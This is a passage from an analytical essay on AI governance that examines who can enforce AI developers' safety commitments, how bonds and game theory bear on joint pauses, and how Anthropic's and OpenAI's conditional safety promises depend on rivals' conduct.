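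The European Union's AI Act carries larger penalties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, and restrict or withdraw them from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's rate of revenue in summer 2026, a 3 percent fine would be about $2 billion, which wouldn't deter a breach worth $5 billion even if punishment were certain. Losing the European market might deter it, since withdrawal would cost Anthropic more than $13 billion a year if Europe supplied a fifth of its revenue.

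| Enforcer | Standing | Motive | Information | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders of a PBC | 2 percent of the stock, or $2 million worth if listed | Most want profit | Company records, if they demand them | Court orders, or damages paid to the company |
| Attorneys general, as supervisors of charities | OpenAI only | Public duty and votes, but also local jobs | Meetings, advance notice and subpoenas | Court orders, with no fixed fine |
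| Donors | OpenAI only, and only if their gifts had a specific purpose | Principle or rivalry | Private files, once a case is under way | Money returned to the charity, executives removed |
| California, under consumer and nuisance law | Any developer doing business there | Public duty and votes, but also local jobs | Subpoenas | $2,500 per violation, loss of profits, court orders |
| European Commission | Any developer offering general-purpose models in the EU | Public duty, but also a wish for investment | Documents and its own tests | Up to 3 percent of turnover, or loss of the market |

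OpenAI has to consider all five of these enforcers, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. OpenAI faces more partly because it made more promises by starting as a charity and taking donations. A founder who noticed this might decide not to start a charity, which would leave no charitable commitments for anyone to enforce in court.

### Rewarding or requiring stronger structures

Governments could also reward companies for adopting a strong governance structure. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that regulators could examine well-governed companies' safety tests less often, or give those companies more freedom in designing them. Governments could prefer such companies when awarding contracts. An independent organisation could hold useful patents and trade secrets, and share them only with companies that have proper governance. These rewards would help with the participation constraint by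 offsetting some of the investment and staff a company loses when it adopts a strict structure.

Such a reward works only if regulators can recognise a strong structure. Suppose lighter regulation is worth $500 million a year to a company. An effective veto over releases costs a reckless company $900 million a year but a careful one only $200 million, because the careful company would have held back most of the vetoed models anyway. Only the careful company will accept the veto to get the reward. But suppose a committee that never objects costs either company just $20 million. If regulators can't tell it from a committee with an effective veto, both companies will set up the committee that never objects and get lighter regulation.

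McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that unusual governance structures could give regulators a false sense of security. Regulators would therefore need to read documents such as OpenAI's unpublished contract on its safety committee's powers, and find out how often the committee had used those powers. Lighter scrutiny also seems the wrong reward for adopting such structures, because management will find it harder to ignore a committee if a regulator may later ask why.

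Contracts are a better reward in that respect, but a government can give or withdraw them for reasons unrelated to corporate governance. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2026 Fortune report that OpenAI struck a deal with the Pentagon hours after President Trump ordered an end to Anthropic's government contracts.

A stricter option is to allow only companies with a federal charter to develop advanced AI. The regulator could set governance rules and revoke the charter of a company that behaved dangerously. Profit-driven companies could then no longer undercut careful ones by avoiding the rules, at least inside the country. Developers might move abroad, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein accept that innovation could slow.

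McDonnell and Rozenshtein also suggest that the government could appoint one or a few directors, though not a majority. Those directors would learn about important decisions early and could speak for the public. But governments want powerful AI for their own armed forces, and the two scholars warn that governments could become the most dangerous actors in an arms race. A director from the defence ministry might press for a faster release. The scholars mention that AI safety organisations could also choose directors. Such directors would probably care more about safety, but the public cannot vote those organisations out.

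A government observer without a vote would have less influence but create fewer of these problems. The observer could warn a regulator about a dangerous release in time for a court to stop it.

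## Promises that depend on what rivals do

A state can take a developer to court but may have no power over the developer's foreign rivals. Even overseers who care only about the public might then drop a safety commitment, because they think pausing alone would not prevent any harm.

In the earlier release decision, a 2 percent chance of disaster meant an average of $24 billion of damage for a gain of $10 billion, so conscientious overseers would refuse to release the model. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, holding back reduces the chance of disaster only to 1.8 percent, because attackers will mostly use the rival's model instead. Holding back then prevents an average of $2.4 billion of damage but still costs the company $10 billion. The rival's overseers can make the same calculation. If both companies held back, they would prevent an average of $24 billion of damage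 at a combined cost of $20 billion, but neither can achieve that alone.

A company that pauses alone may also lose influence over everyone else. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads the field but would not create the wider deliberation Anthropic wanted. The argument may be right, but a company that thinks well of its own influence will always find it persuasive.

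### A bond between two companies

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause until their safeguards are ready. The table shows what one of them gets, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gets more by continuing. So both continue and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading developers.

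Suppose each company deposits a bond worth 2, which it forfeits only if it continues while the other pauses. A company that breaks a joint pause now gets 2 instead of 4, less than the 3 it would get by pausing, so mutual pausing is stable. But if its rival continues, a company still gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing, so mutual continuing is stable too.

Which of the two happens depends on trust and verification. Let *r* be the probability that the rival pauses, *B* the bond, and *d* the chance that someone detects a breach and collects the bond. Pausing is the better choice when

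3*r* > (4 − *dB*)*r* + (1 − *r*),

which simplifies to *r* > 1/(*dB*). With a bond of 2 and perfect detection, the company pauses if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do so. If detection works 80 percent of the time, it needs 62.5 percent. If detection works only half the time, no amount of trust is enough. A bond of 10 with 80 percent detection lowers the requirement to 12.5 percent.

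A stricter bond, which a company forfeits whenever it continues, would remove the bad outcome, because each company would then prefer to pause whatever the other did. But few companies would sign it first. If only one signed, its rival would continue, and the signer would get 0 at best instead of 1. A company that signs the conditional bond alone loses nothing, since the rival continues and the condition never applies. Conditional promises therefore meet the participation constraint easily, but they may not change what companies do, because the condition may never apply.

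Developers face this choice with each new model, so the fear of retaliation can partly replace a bond. If each company pauses until the other continues, and never pauses again after that, pausing is worthwhile without a bond when the chance of another round is above one third. The threat does not deter a company that thinks winning this round will put it ahead for good.

### A race with one winner

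Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed that situation in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids a disaster.

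A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), or 1 if that is lower. If all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is lower, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If it were more careful than this, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. The table gives the average chance of disaster when μ and *e* are both 1.

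| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% |

More information makes the race more dangerous, because teams that know they are close take fewer precautions to keep up. More teams usually make it more dangerous too, but if each team knows only its own capability and *e* is 0.1, adding a third team lowers the risk slightly, from 39.4 to 37.5 percent. The best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, so it can be more cautious without falling behind.

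In the model, teams choose their safety level once, can't make agreements and face no laws. In reality, developers release many AI models, several companies can profit at once, and a company in third place can also cause a disaster. Some safety work also makes a product better, so it doesn't always slow a company down.

The result on information concerns information about capability, but companies in the two-company game need to know whether the rival has really paused. Ideally, then, companies would publish much more about their safeguards than about how they make progress. In practice the two are hard to separate. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic redacted its August 2026 risk report to remove details that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions also kept METR, which had read the full report, from discussing forecasts that readers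 would need to judge the risk.

A company could also promise to lower *e*. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project with similar values if that project came close to building human-level AI first. But OpenAI kept the right to decide which projects qualified.

### How rivals entered the safety policies

In its original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Even then, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. By 2025 it had widened the exception to cover any leading developer that crossed a danger threshold without comparable safeguards.

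Rivals' conduct had figured in the exceptions to Anthropic's policy, and in February 2026 it became central to the policy. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the current version, Anthropic calls models "highly capable" if they cross its threshold for automating AI research, and its promises vary with the situation.

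| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary |
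| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but "not necessarily delay" |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider" pausing |

The promise to match competitors is hard to trigger because it requires evidence about all of them. If there are five competitors, and Anthropic has an independent 80 percent chance of confirming that each one is careful, it will confirm all five only about 33 percent of the time.

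OpenAI added its clause on rivals in April 2025, and Fortune reported criticism of it at the time. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's. Suppose three companies with this clause have safeguards rated 8 out of 10 for strictness, and a fourth releases a similar model with safeguards rated 2. If the other conditions hold, all three may drop to just above 2, so the least careful developer determines the minimum for the others.

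OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's when neither company can find out what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's requirement still applies in that case, because OpenAI may loosen it only if it can show that a rival is careless. Anthropic has promised no delay, because it accepts a firm requirement to delay only if it can show that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful.

The rewritten framework may not include the clause, though OpenAI was still citing the 2025 version in September 2026. Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in February 2025, warning that its use of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

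### What Anthropic told investors

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei and senior scientists at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to Fortune (2026).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the idea into a three-step plan. Developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Their support is weak evidence of what they would do, because in the two-company game each company prefers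 a joint pause to a race but would still break the pause if it could.

Anthropic's prospectus took the same position in October. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. The prospectus also presents AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan, and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't develop such AI. Because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, it is probably a better guide to the company's plans than an essay.

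Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic told investors on November 2 that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for automated research. Eight days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because it expected AI to double the pace of progress. Zinner explains that Anthropic based this judgement on forecasts about future models and doesn't think its newest released model has crossed the threshold.

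A model that crosses this threshold also counts as "highly capable" under the conditional promises. Yet neither promise to delay seems to apply. Amodei wrote in September that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no competitor was close. After the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents at other developers, it would also struggle to show that every competitor had the risk under control. Anthropic still has to carry out the other measures it planned for this point, such as logging all critical development work and using AI to check the logs for threats. It told investors it was still evaluating the implications.

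Anthropic may yet go further than its prospectus. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei writes that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the proposed rules voluntarily and hopes to formalise them.

### A realistic promise or an excuse

The case for conditional promises is that a company might keep them, and people ignore promises they expect a company to break. A promise to match careful rivals at least gives those rivals a reason to be careful. Amodei also thinks a leading company's example can get others to improve their safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

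The case against conditional promises is that two companies that make them can each truthfully cite the other as its reason for not acting, indefinitely. GovAI credits Anthropic with being honest about its constraints but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse. Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that a company racing to the front to lead on safety gives its rivals a reason to race too.

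Whether a conditional promise helps depends largely on what the company does when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a rival has a 60 percent chance of pausing. The company can confirm a pause 30 percent of the time and a decision to continue 70 percent of the time. The payoffs are the same as in the two-company game, and someone always collects the bond after a breach.

| Rule | How often the company pauses | How often it pauses alone | Average payoff, no bond | Average payoff, bond of 2 |
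|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause only with proof that the rival has paused | 18% | Never | 2.62 | 1.78 |
| Pause unless there is proof that the rival has continued | 72% | 12% | 2.08 | 2.08 |

A company that hasn't posted a bond does better to pause only if it has proof that its rival has paused, and it will rarely pause. If the company has posted a bond, it does better to pause unless it has proof that the rival hasn't. Anthropic's promises to delay resemble the rule for a company without a bond, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has attached a bond to its promise.

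### Who decides that the condition is met

If a company's promise lets it continue development when its rivals are careless, anyone who owns its stock gains from concluding that they are. Evidence about rivals is usually thin, so even an honest executive can give too much weight to a rumour about a competitor's rushed tests.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve its risk reports. But if the argument that rivals would create most of the risk anyway plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. For these reports, the trustees refuse approval if they don't respond, and they own no stock that would rise in value if they agreed. The rule is weak because the executives who write the report can avoid this extra step by playing down the argument about rivals.

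Anthropic also lets the trustees request an outside review and approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company. But the reviewers read Anthropic's account of its rivals and can't check it inside those companies. OpenAI's clause doesn't require anyone outside management to confirm that a rival has released something dangerous. The Safety and Security Committee could halt OpenAI's release if it disagreed, but it would have to know that management was relying on the clause.

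A certifier with access to several companies could do better. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's unredacted August report, and in November 2026 OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. An organisation that worked inside both companies could tell each one whether the other had paused, without revealing how either builds its models. The companies would then have the information they need in the two-company game, without most of the information that increases the danger in the race model. But evaluators still need a company's invitation, and one that can't enter a Chinese laboratory can't certify that every competitor is careful.

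### Joint industry bodies

Companies could also create a joint body to hold the bonds and pay the certifier, so that no company chose its own certifier. The nearest existing organisation is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It publishes research and helps its members share information about threats, but it can't fine a member or stop a release.

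Experience in other industries suggests that penalties matter. American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the deadly gas leak at Bhopal in India. At first, it had no outside inspections or real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. Some members probably joined to benefit from the programme's reputation.

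The nuclear industry did better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends engineers from other companies to inspect each plant. Its ratings affect what a plant pays for insurance, and a government regulator can shut down a plant that ignores serious problems. The companies also knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. AI developers also have some interest in preventing accidents at one another's companies, but they compete for customers much more directly than power companies do, so each has more to gain when another stops.

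Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to delay their products can look like a cartel. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A government could approve a narrow agreement on safety, or require every developer under its jurisdiction to pause under the same conditions. Like the stricter bond, a legal requirement would prevent a company from using a rival's conduct as an excuse, unless that rival was abroad.
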